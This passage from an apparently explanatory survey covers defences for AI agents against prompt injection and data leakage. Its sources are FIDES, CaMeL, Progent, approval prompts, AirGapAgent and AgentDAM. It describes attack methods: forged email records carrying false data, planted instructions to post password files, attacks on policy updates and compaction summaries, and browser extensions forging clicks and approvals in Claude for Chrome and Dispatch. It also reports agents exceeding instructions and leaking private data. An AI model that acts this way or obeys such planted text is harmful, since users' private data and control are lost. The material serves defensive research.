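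Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a property that rules out direct flows of confidential data into places an attacker can see. It does not cover what an attacker can infer from which tools the agent called, how long it took or how large its network messages were. A stronger property, non-interference, would also cover leaks through the agent's choice of actions. The researchers rejected it as too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

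Blocking a tool call can still leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a computer-checked proof that an attacker who sees a blocked call and its arguments can learn about private notes that influenced it. Showing only the tool's name reveals nothing about the notes. Developers should therefore keep the arguments of blocked calls out of any error message or log that outsiders can read.

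CaMeL's strict mode tracks influence through a program's decisions as well as its data. Leaks through decisions are slow, and for most users they are less dangerous than losing a whole mailbox in one email, unless the secret is a single fact such as a diagnosis.

### False data

Choi and colleagues studied attacks that give an agent false information without changing its instructions. For example, a mail tool returns each message as a record with separate fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with Alice as the sender. The tool treats this as ordinary text, but the model may read it as a second email from Alice. Conventional attacks on software require exact punctuation, but this attack worked on GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of attempts even with dollar signs in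 place of quotation marks.

The researchers added 108 attacks of this type to AgentDojo. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's ordinary injected instructions. CaMeL with its policies switched off, which leaves only the dual-model pattern, reduced the rate to 25.0%. The fake record can still make the quarantined model extract the wrong value, although it can't change the plan.

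With normal policies the rate was 23.1%, though the labelling bug makes that figure a poor guide to what the design could do. Strict mode stopped every attack, but CaMeL then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, against 86.5% for the undefended agent. Part of that loss may come from the test, since the researchers extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user. They did not test normal mode with the bug fixed, so nobody knows how much of the loss is necessary.

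Another measure, which takes far fewer resources, is to add random characters to the field names so that an attacker can't forge a matching record. This reduced the rate to 28.7%, and the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks. It didn't help when the agent processed a whole list, for instance by adding up transactions, because a fake entry still counted towards the total.

Correct labels protect against some lies. The stranger's false address for the clinic would have an untrusted label and wouldn't belong to a permitted reader, so either of the two rules would stop the assistant from sending letters there without asking the user. But if the stranger posed as the clinic and gave the wrong time for an appointment, a calendar policy that accepts details from email, as in the FIDES meeting example, would let the assistant copy that time into the calendar. The user would then miss her appointment,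 even though no data had leaked.

The same gap affects summaries. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the plan then delivers as intended. Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully protects against planted instructions and forbidden data flows, but not at all against slanted judgement or malicious tools. A summary from such a system is therefore only as reliable as the messages it summarizes.

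### Later research and first products

Information-flow control can also stop people from talking an agent into disclosing private data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that hold one person's private information while dealing with another person. In one attack, the other person asks the agent to tidy a document that mixes real and invented records about someone. The agent refuses to delete the real records, which reveals which ones are real. Even with an elaborate prompt that made them check identities and ask for consent, agents leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items under the paper's three new attacks.

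The FlowSeal defence labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent has noticed a privacy issue. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. Agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best prompt-based defence. FlowSeal still uses a model to judge whether a text reveals a protected record. That model doesn't see the conversation, but it is the obvious target for an attacker who knows the system.

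Other researchers are extending CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* checks a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must happen in what order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with systems of several agents, where an injection planted in one agent's database can spread to the next agent.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent sorts bug reports on the software platform GitHub, and one report contains an instruction to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES is designed to prevent the leak even if the model follows this instruction. The agent can open the file, but the framework then labels the agent's context private. Because the commenting tool accepts only public data, the framework blocks the call and can ask a person to decide.

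Microsoft has since worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and on labels for the data that GitHub supplies to agents. Data from public projects counts as public and untrusted, and data from private projects counts as private and trusted. This is a sensible start, but somebody could make a stranger's text trusted by pasting it into a private project. In Copilot CLI, the policies cover only selected GitHub tools. Microsoft also proposes treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so the same rules would cover the kind of image request that leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

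For other tools, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels to existing services, with support for selected mail and chat functions. A developer who connects a new service has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it, and choose or write a policy. CaMeL's designers also list writing and maintaining policies among its main burdens. An inbox assistant is one of the easier cases because every email already lists its sender and recipients. Costa and colleagues suggest using those as the permitted readers. A folder of scanned medical letters has no such list, so someone would have to decide who may read each one.

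## Explicit authorisation: Progent, approval prompts and Claude for Chrome

Deciding who may read each medical letter settles only part of what the inbox assistant may do with it. Before the assistant sends a letter anywhere, the system around it needs answers to three questions:

- Who is asking: the user, or someone whose text the assistant has read?
- What may the assistant do on that person's behalf?
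- Does this particular action serve the request that the person made?

A login establishes who the user is, and permissions limit what the assistant can do for her. A manipulated assistant passes both checks because it uses her real login and the permissions she granted. The only way to tell that forwarding the letters to a stranger is wrong is to compare it with her request.

### What an access token limits

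When the user connects the assistant to her mailbox, the mail service normally asks her to confirm the connection and then issues an access token, so she doesn't have to share her password. The token is a long string of characters that the assistant's program sends with each request. Its scope lists the operations it allows, such as reading mail but not sending it, and it expires after a set time, often about an hour. OAuth is the usual standard for this kind of access. The user can cancel the token without changing her password, which matters after a breach.

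OAuth scopes are a simple way to enforce least privilege. For example, the token for an assistant that only summarises mail can omit permission to send it. But in *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that scopes are too broad for agents. A scope covers an operation such as making transfers, but the user's task may imply only one transfer of $100 to Bob. They propose treating a task as permission only for the specific operations it implies. Similarly, a mailbox scope that lets the assistant answer the clinic also lets it send every medical letter to a stranger.

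Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does little against manipulation because the assistant holds a valid token and can misuse it in seconds.

### The confused deputy

David C compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, and an assistant with all its user's rights is a clear case of that problem. Norm Hardy named it in 1988 after an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where the company also kept its billing records. A user told it to save debugging output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

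Some agent software makes the same mistake. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects language models to chat apps and tools, and three related programs. None of them gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what she may do. One keeps such an identifier but drops it before the text reaches the model, and another supplies only a chat number and an unverified first name. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is its owner, but uses the result only to block certain tools. Its developers defend this as deliberate, because they assume one trusted operator. The person typing may be trustworthy, but not everyone whose documents the agent reads will be.

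The researchers then tested whether models decide well once they have the missing facts. Each of SudoBench's 135 scenarios has two versions that differ in one fact supplied by the surrounding program. In one scenario, a memo's author asks the agent to email a client contact list to a colleague, and the program marks the author as either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. A model passes only if it obeys the verified colleague and refuses the outsider.

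Without these facts, the model cannot tell the two versions apart. Ten leading models from early 2026 carried out both requests in 55% of the pairs and passed only 5.8%, because of random variation in their answers. When the program labelled every source and listed the user's permissions, they passed 49%. A perfect check that blocked every unauthorised call would raise this only to 63%, because the models still failed to complete 37% of the authorised requests. When they gave a reason, they most often said that the data was sensitive.

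The 37% may overstate the problem. A scenario ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so a model that asked for confirmation before emailing personnel data would fail, even though many employers would want it to ask. The unauthorised actions are harder to excuse. Siu and colleagues conclude that authorisation checks belong in the program around the model. Three of them also worked on Progent, which is one such check.

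### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a rule-checking program between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the arguments (the values the agent fills in, such as a recipient). Ordinary code checks every call against the rules. It applies prohibitions first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant to summarise today's mail and tell the clinic that she accepts her appointment. In simplified notation, a policy for this request might be:

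```
allow   read_mail    when date == "2026-12-05"
allow   send_email   when to == "records@clinic.example"
                     and attachments.length == 0
forbid  send_email   when cc.length > 0 or bcc.length > 0
```

The stranger's email may still persuade the model to look for medical letters, but no rule allows a file search, so the search fails. A message to the stranger fails too. Without the prohibition, a manipulated assistant could copy the stranger in, because the rule above it checks only the main recipient. After a blocked call, the assistant receives an error message with the reason and can carry on with the summary.

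This policy can't evaluate free text, so a manipulated assistant could paste another of today's messages into its note to the clinic. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent also doesn't track where a value came from. If the address in the rule came from the stranger's false notice about the clinic, the check would let the message go to the stranger. CaMeL and FIDES would instead label that address as untrusted. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no forbidden call, such as slanting a summary or steering the agent towards one of several suitable hotels.

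### Who writes the policy

Few people would write a policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model do it. The model writes the first policy using only the user's request and the list of tools, neither of which the attacker controls. As the agent works, the model proposes updates to the policy, and by then it is reading untrusted content.

Progent therefore checks each update with an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

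A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one.

In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read emails and post messages, and someone has to approve them. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, Progent automatically restricts posting to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this email misleads the model that writes the policy, someone would again have to approve adding the tool for sending email.

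*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls hand-written policies error-prone and warns that updates may loosen the limits when tool results contain an attack. The solver prevents the limits from being loosened silently, but it can't stop an approver from agreeing to the change. The approver's job is difficult because Alice's legitimate request and the stranger's both arrive as text in an email. Approvals should at least be rare, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo required one.

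A sensible compromise is to write a few permanent rules by hand and let the model write the rest. Progent accepts permanent rules from developers, employers and users, and the model's policies cannot override any prohibition in those rules. The user could permanently forbid the assistant to attach anything from her medical folder unless the message goes to her clinic.

### How well Progent has held up

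On AgentDojo, the benchmark that the CaMeL and FIDES teams also used, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without a marked drop in completed tasks. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test to imitate a user who agrees to everything. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything untrusted. Human review of every policy and expansion reduced the rate to zero, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would reject any malicious address.

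They also tried three adaptive attacks on the policy updates, including one that told the model to permit whatever tools the attacker needed. Narisetty and colleagues report that these attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

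| AgentDojo setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

This is thin evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which probably means it was a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote a single template by hand, whereas the twelve model-level defences were tested against automated searches and hundreds of human competitors. The test covered one weak model and only eight user tasks per setting. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe,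 builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

The test offers even less support for using Progent in an inbox assistant. In the office setting, which includes email, no attack succeeded even without a defence, and Progent halved the share of tasks completed. Some of that drop may come from using such a small model to write the policies, since Shi and colleagues saw no similar drop with GPT-4o. The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

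### When a summary replaces the user's request

Progent depends on the user having written the text it treats as her request. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail in long sessions. When a conversation gets too long for the model's context, the program running the agent has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, put the summary where a user's message would go in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded.

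In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because her question doesn't call for one. When the agent's context is later compacted into a summary, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then derives a new policy from the summary and allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

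Progent normally writes its first policy once per session. Fei and colleagues changed it to write one for each request because this raised the agent's completion rate on later tasks from 12% to 68%. The failure therefore occurred in a modified version of Progent, though a long-running assistant would need a similar change.

Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. When summarising, leading models often flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had already said whom to pay, but an attacker's notice gave a different payment account as plain information. When she asked the agent to pay the rent, policies based on her own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, while policies based on the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

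Fei and colleagues also prove a limit for any system that sees only text, with no record of who wrote it. If p(L) is the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record and p(A) the chance that it accepts one from a forged record, then

p(L) − p(A) ≤ TV

where TV measures how different the two kinds of record look, as in the argument by Pant and colleagues. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of real records perfectly, TV is 0 and the system accepts both equally often.

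The remedy is to keep the user's words separate. The program attaches a cryptographic tag to each of her messages when it arrives and copies it unchanged through every compaction. The agent reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the tagged messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets an empty policy and can do nothing. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked episodes or under eight adaptive attacks. An attacker who can tamper with the stored records can still stop the agent, and anything the user pastes into a message is still treated as her words.

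### What an approval prompt has to show

Progent, CaMeL and FIDES can all pass difficult cases to a person, so their security partly depends on what that person sees. A prompt that reads "Allow the assistant to send an email?" is nearly useless. A prompt for sending a medical letter should show the recipient's full address, the name of the letter, where the address came from and which request the message is meant to fulfil. The user has a fair chance of noticing the false clinic address if the prompt also shows that the address first appeared last week, in a message from an unknown sender.

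The program should build this description from the tool call, not from the agent's explanation, because a manipulated agent could describe the stranger as the clinic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that, for the same reason, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations.

### How often people say yes

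In that account, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. It is more worrying that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

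Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Early in a session they caught about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%.

An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the user would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, which hardly justifies prompting the user for every action.

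Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its classifier, and the testers were not risking their own files. People might take more care over a request to send their own medical letter. The decline over a session is still good evidence of fatigue, because the artificial conditions stayed the same throughout.

People rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests asking people to approve a whole task once instead of approving each step, although many of those rejections may have been requests for a different approach. An injection can also divert the agent after someone has approved a harmless plan, so code would still have to keep the agent to that plan.

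### Letting software decide

Anthropic made the classifier, called auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users in August, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps on several plans. Before an action runs, the classifier checks whether the action is safe and matches what the user asked for. It isn't given the web pages or files the agent has read, so text an attacker plants in them can't reach it directly. This makes it a harder target than the detectors that Nasr and colleagues beat.

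It is still a model-level defence. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. In an outside evaluation of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. However, the evaluators had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against the classifier.

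Software can also learn an individual's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that permissions granted at installation fail because nobody knows in advance what an agent will need, while asking each time interrupts people too often. They asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant should share in various situations, and built a system that predicts a person's choices from their own earlier decisions and those of similar people. The system was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when limited to high-confidence predictions. Without any earlier decisions from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%.

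At 85.1% accuracy, the system gets about one decision in seven wrong, which is too many for medical letters. It would be more reasonable to use only its confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. But participants often granted too much or too little, so an accurate prediction can reproduce their mistakes. Predicting that someone would share a letter with her clinic also does not establish that an address belongs to the clinic.

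### When a script can give the user's consent

Asking for approval does not protect the user if software can give that approval. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw that Manifold Security had found in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude work with the user's signed-in accounts. Another extension able to run scripts on Claude's website could forge the click that starts a built-in task. Three of the nine such tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this.

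In the default mode, the user had to approve the forged task before it could read anything. If she had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without a prompt. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step and 9.6 without it. It also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off the permission checks, although only the extension could change that setting. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts the research among four disclosures about AI agents within about ten days.

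Anthropic had already limited an earlier attack on the extension, ClaudeBleed, by replacing free-form instructions from outside with the nine fixed tasks. Manifold reported the remaining problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day but closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the click problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It also said that the extension used the panel setting only for tasks the user had agreed to run unattended. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged on 7 July, eight releases later. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly to the findings, although Manifold had proposed a one-line fix for the forged click.

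In August, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the classifier would approve actions by default. In Anthropic's tests with safeguards on, injection attacks using hostile web content succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against three other models. A forged click instead supplies the request itself, so a classifier comparing the agent's actions with that request could find a perfect match.

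Researchers at Forever Security demonstrated a more serious version in November. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), they targeted Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude on a computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from Claude's website, and the approval prompts appeared on the same page. A browser extension with access to that page sent instructions in the user's name and clicked every "Allow" button. Claude initially held back from installing an unfamiliar software package, but installed it after a follow-up message. The package only opened a calculator, though the researchers say an attacker could have used the same method to steal files. They reported no real attacks.

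Anthropic had accepted that report as valid in May and closed it as a duplicate of a known issue. The researchers say Anthropic told them in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month, but they could still exploit the flaw in early November. They also say that two other Claude features have the same design, but they have not published tests of either.

The remedy is to show the prompt somewhere that neither the agent nor a browser extension can control, such as a separate app on the user's phone, and to accept approval only from there. The designer should reserve these prompts for a few actions, such as sending a medical letter to an address the user has never written to, or the user will soon approve them as automatically as the testers did.

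## Data minimisation: AirGapAgent and AgentDAM

Data minimisation means processing only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. An agent can't leak data it doesn't have, so minimisation must limit both what the agent is given and what it can fetch. Otherwise, a manipulated agent with file search can retrieve a user's medical letters itself.

### Why agents collect more than they need

Much of the excess comes from how developers connect agents to data. A database can restrict access to particular rows and columns, but Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a file usually has no such rules of its own, so an agent that can open a spreadsheet can read all of it. A search tool returns whatever best matches the query, and although the agent may need only one sentence, the rest stays in its context for later steps. Developers are also tempted to grant too much access, because doing so causes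 fewer complaints than a failed task.

When a web form asks for information the user hasn't supplied, a person would often leave the field blank, but *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tend to search the user's other records for it.

### Contextual integrity

An agent can't rely on a fixed list of secret data types to decide what to withhold, because whether a fact is appropriate to share depends on the setting. The user's diagnosis belongs in a message to her clinic but not in a restaurant booking, while her peanut allergy belongs in both. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity therefore defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged by the norms of the setting.

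*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, the setting, and the terms of the exchange, such as a promise of confidentiality. Changing any one of these can make a proper flow improper. For example, a clinic may send a patient's diagnosis to another doctor treating her, but not to her employer.

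The theory doesn't supply the norms, and people disagree about them. For *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) asked people which of two edited versions of a message protected privacy better. In more than half the cases, the raters' consensus score was below 0.8 out of 1.

An attacker can also exploit contextual integrity by lying about the context. If an assistant may share a diagnosis with a clinic, the attacker only has to convince it that he is the clinic.

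### AirGapAgent: selecting the data before contact

Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google call this kind of lie context hijacking. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other party claims that aliens are invading and that the agent must disclose the user's age to save the Earth. The agent sometimes complied. The researchers also had a model invent more plausible excuses, such as a claim that the user had consented.

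AirGapAgent splits the agent in two. When the user asks for a restaurant table, a selector (a language model with its own prompt) reads her request and her stored data and picks out the data needed for the booking. A second model then talks to the restaurant, using only that data. Nothing the restaurant writes reaches the selector. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the request goes to the user, who can approve it.

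However persuasive the restaurant is, it can extract at most the data the selector chose. This limit doesn't depend on how well the second model resists manipulation, which is the main attraction of the design.

The researchers tested it on eight tasks, such as a job interview, using 20 invented people, each described by 26 facts such as phone number, medication and religion. In the main test, which left out the hardest facts and tasks, the agent answered multiple-choice questions and could refuse.

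| Model | Private facts protected: ordinary agent, plain questions | Ordinary agent, hijacked | AirGapAgent, hijacked | Proper questions answered, plain: ordinary agent, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9%, 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1%, 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6%, 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1%, 83.2% |

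These models are long obsolete, and the attacker asked only one question at a time. Even so, the gap between the hijacked agents is large, and their design explains it better than any property of the models. Most of the data AirGapAgent leaked under attack was data that the selector should have left out. Gemini Ultra's good score is partly circular, because the same model had labelled which facts were private. For example, it labelled holiday preferences as appropriate for a recruiter to ask about.

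The selector depends heavily on how specific the user's request is. When it was given only the general area, such as health care, and not the task, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without hijacking. For film recommendations, it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. People often make vague requests like "sort out my appointment", so a designer would have to make the assistant ask what the appointment is for before it selects any data.

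Bagdasarian and colleagues assume that the stored data is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a profile that the user filled in. But a selector that reads a mailbox also reads the stranger's email, which could contain a false claim that the booking requires her medical letters and so manipulate the selector itself. A selector that chose by folder, date and verified sender, without reading message text, would be safer but would sometimes select the wrong messages.

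### AgentDAM: needless disclosure without an attacker

Agents also disclose data that nobody tried to steal. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site for sharing code. Each of the 246 tasks combined an instruction with a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant private ones. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code using a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence, and it mentioned the absence when it approved the code.

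A judge model (GPT-4o) checked everything the agent typed or clicked against a list of the facts it should have kept out. Paraphrases counted as leaks, but anonymous references such as "Customer 1" didn't. One leaked fact was enough to count the task as a leak.

The researchers then added a prompt that told the agent to use as little data as possible, listed what counted as sensitive, and gave worked examples.

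| Model | Tasks with a leak | With the privacy prompt | Tasks completed, without and with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5%, 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1%, 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0%, 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3%, 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2%, 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0%, 30.9% |

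An agent that gives up early has little chance to leak data, so low leak rates should be compared with how many tasks each agent completed. Claude finished only 12 of the 114 forum tasks, so it is hard to judge how well it protects data. Llama 3.3's low rate is stronger evidence of data protection. It finished 27 forum tasks and leaked data in 13, while GPT-4o, given the pages in the same text form, finished 30 and leaked data in 65.

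Most leaks came from long pieces of writing. One agent, asked to seek relationship advice anonymously, pasted in the couple's whole conversation, including names and an employer. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, and the prompt reduced that to 18. The prompt did not reduce leaks in GitLab comments (10 of 20 before, 11 after).

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each private fact would be acceptable, and concluded that such questions make models look more discreet than they are. The figures in that comparison don't support that general claim, because the column for actual behaviour repeats the task-completion rates. If the privacy scores from the main results are used instead, the claim clearly holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested.

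In AgentDAM, filtering the document before the agent saw it reduced leaks less than the prompt did. With GPT-4o, leaks fell to 14.2% with the filter and 8.5% with the prompt, and the agent completed about as many tasks with either. AgentDAM did not test attempts to talk the agent out of its instructions, so these results don't show whether the prompt would still do better under attack than a filter like AirGapAgent's selector.

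### Privacy instructions under attack

*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added an attacker. In its simulations, one person's agent holds another person's data, and a third person is allowed to see only some of it. For instance, Emily sends her assistant David a meeting time and her ID number. Emily's subordinate Mike asks David's agent for both, but he is entitled only to the time. The researchers compared three defences: a fixed privacy prompt, a guard model that blocks improper messages, and an instructor model that reads each new message and advises the agent on what to share next.

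| Defence, before training | Private items withheld, ordinary requests | Private items withheld, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt | 48.1% | 11.8% |
| Guard | 47.0% | 19.6% |
| Instructor | 75.9% | 38.1% |

The attacker's most successful methods were false claims of urgency, authority and consent. A prompt that works well in AgentDAM's non-adversarial setting could therefore be nearly useless against a determined attacker.

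Wen and colleagues then trained the instructor on conversations in which it had failed. On 100 new cases the agent withheld 94.2% of private items and shared 80.6% of the items it was supposed to share. Against a fresh round of attacks on the training cases, it withheld 79.5%. With a trained guard instead, it withheld only 50.3%. The guard also made the agent less helpful because it blocked a whole message without identifying which part was the problem. Some agents kept resending the blocked message and eventually stopped.

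The results depended heavily on the training reward. An instructor rewarded only for protecting privacy withheld 97.4% of private items in the new cases but let the agent share only 48.0% of the permitted ones. A privacy score therefore means little without the matching figure for useful disclosures.

When attacked, even the best version disclosed about a fifth of the private items. The instructor reads the attacker's messages, so the attacker can manipulate it too. Shim and colleagues call this a structural weakness of defences in which a model makes the privacy decision from a conversation that the attacker helps to write. In Wen and colleagues' example, AirGapAgent would keep Emily's ID number away from the agent that answers Mike. The instructor could still help decide what to say about the remaining data.

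### Minimising by operation

A task can need a lot of data even when each step needs little. Spain's AEPD illustrates this with an agent that handles an email. Checking the language doesn't require the recipient's name, and sending the message doesn't require analysing its content. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send the clinic her latest letter with a short covering note. The AEPD's example covers two of the steps below, and the same reasoning applies to the others.

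| Operation | Data it needs | Data it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Find the letter | Source and date of each file | The text of the letters |
| Write the note | The user's request | The letter |
| Check the language | The note | The clinic's name and address |
| Send | The address, the note and the file | Any reading of the contents |

Ordinary code can do the first and last steps, so no model has to read the letter. A planted instruction in another email wouldn't reach the model either, because no step loads that email. The gain is smaller when the request depends on what the letter says. If the user asks whether her treatment clashes with her holiday, a model has to read the letter and at least the dates of the trip.

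If the data is in a database, the program can enforce these limits field by field. Lahjouji and Colaco describe masking views, which show each user or program only the columns its declared purpose requires. A booking agent at the clinic could see a patient's name and free appointment times but not the diagnosis. The same survey covers systems that check a model's database query against the access policy before running it, which is safer than asking the model to write only permitted queries.

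The program should also keep retrieved data for as short a time as possible. It can load the medical letter into a fresh context, extract the date of the next appointment, pass only that date to the assistant and discard the rest. A later injection would then be unable to expose the letter, because it would not be in the assistant's context. The benefit disappears if the assistant saves the letter in its memory.

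### Redaction and pseudonyms

When a model has to read a document, the program can still remove details first. Redaction deletes a detail, and abstraction makes it vaguer, so that "New York" becomes "a city in the US". Pseudonymisation replaces a detail with a consistent stand-in, such as "Patient 1" for a name. The program records which name each stand-in replaced and puts the real name back into the finished text, so the model can write a letter to someone whose name it never sees.

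Zhou and colleagues tried to find out how much of this a model can tolerate. They framed minimisation as an optimisation problem:

maximise Priv(a) subject to Util(a) ≥ γ

where a is a choice to keep, abstract or redact each sensitive detail, Priv measures privacy, Util measures how good the model's answer is, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. A message with n details has 3ⁿ possible versions. The search starts from the most heavily edited version that might work and restores detail a step at a time until the answer passes.

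For everyday requests, GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers with 85.7% of the details redacted and another 8.6% abstracted. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% of the details left intact. Stronger models can apparently fill in what is missing, which helps because they usually run on computers the user doesn't control.

But the search can't protect anyone in practice, because it compares each answer with the one the model gives to the full message. A real system has to predict which details the model will need. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict this, the models mostly kept too much and tended to abstract details they could have deleted. The study also used single messages to a chatbot. An agent that works through several steps has more chances to discover that it needs a detail that was removed.

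The researchers had two other models guess the hidden details from the edited text. The models correctly guessed 2.7% to 7.7% of redacted details and 5.6% to 14.9% of abstracted ones, depending on the dataset. Redaction is therefore the better default when the task can still be completed without the redacted details.

### Harmless fragments that identify someone together

Those guessers had only the message, and an attacker who can combine it with other information will do better. Suppose a company removes the names from its sick-leave records before an agent analyses them. One record is for a part-time employee over 60 in a department of 40 people. If a tenth of the department works part-time, a quarter is over 60 and the two are unrelated, only about one person fits (40 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1).

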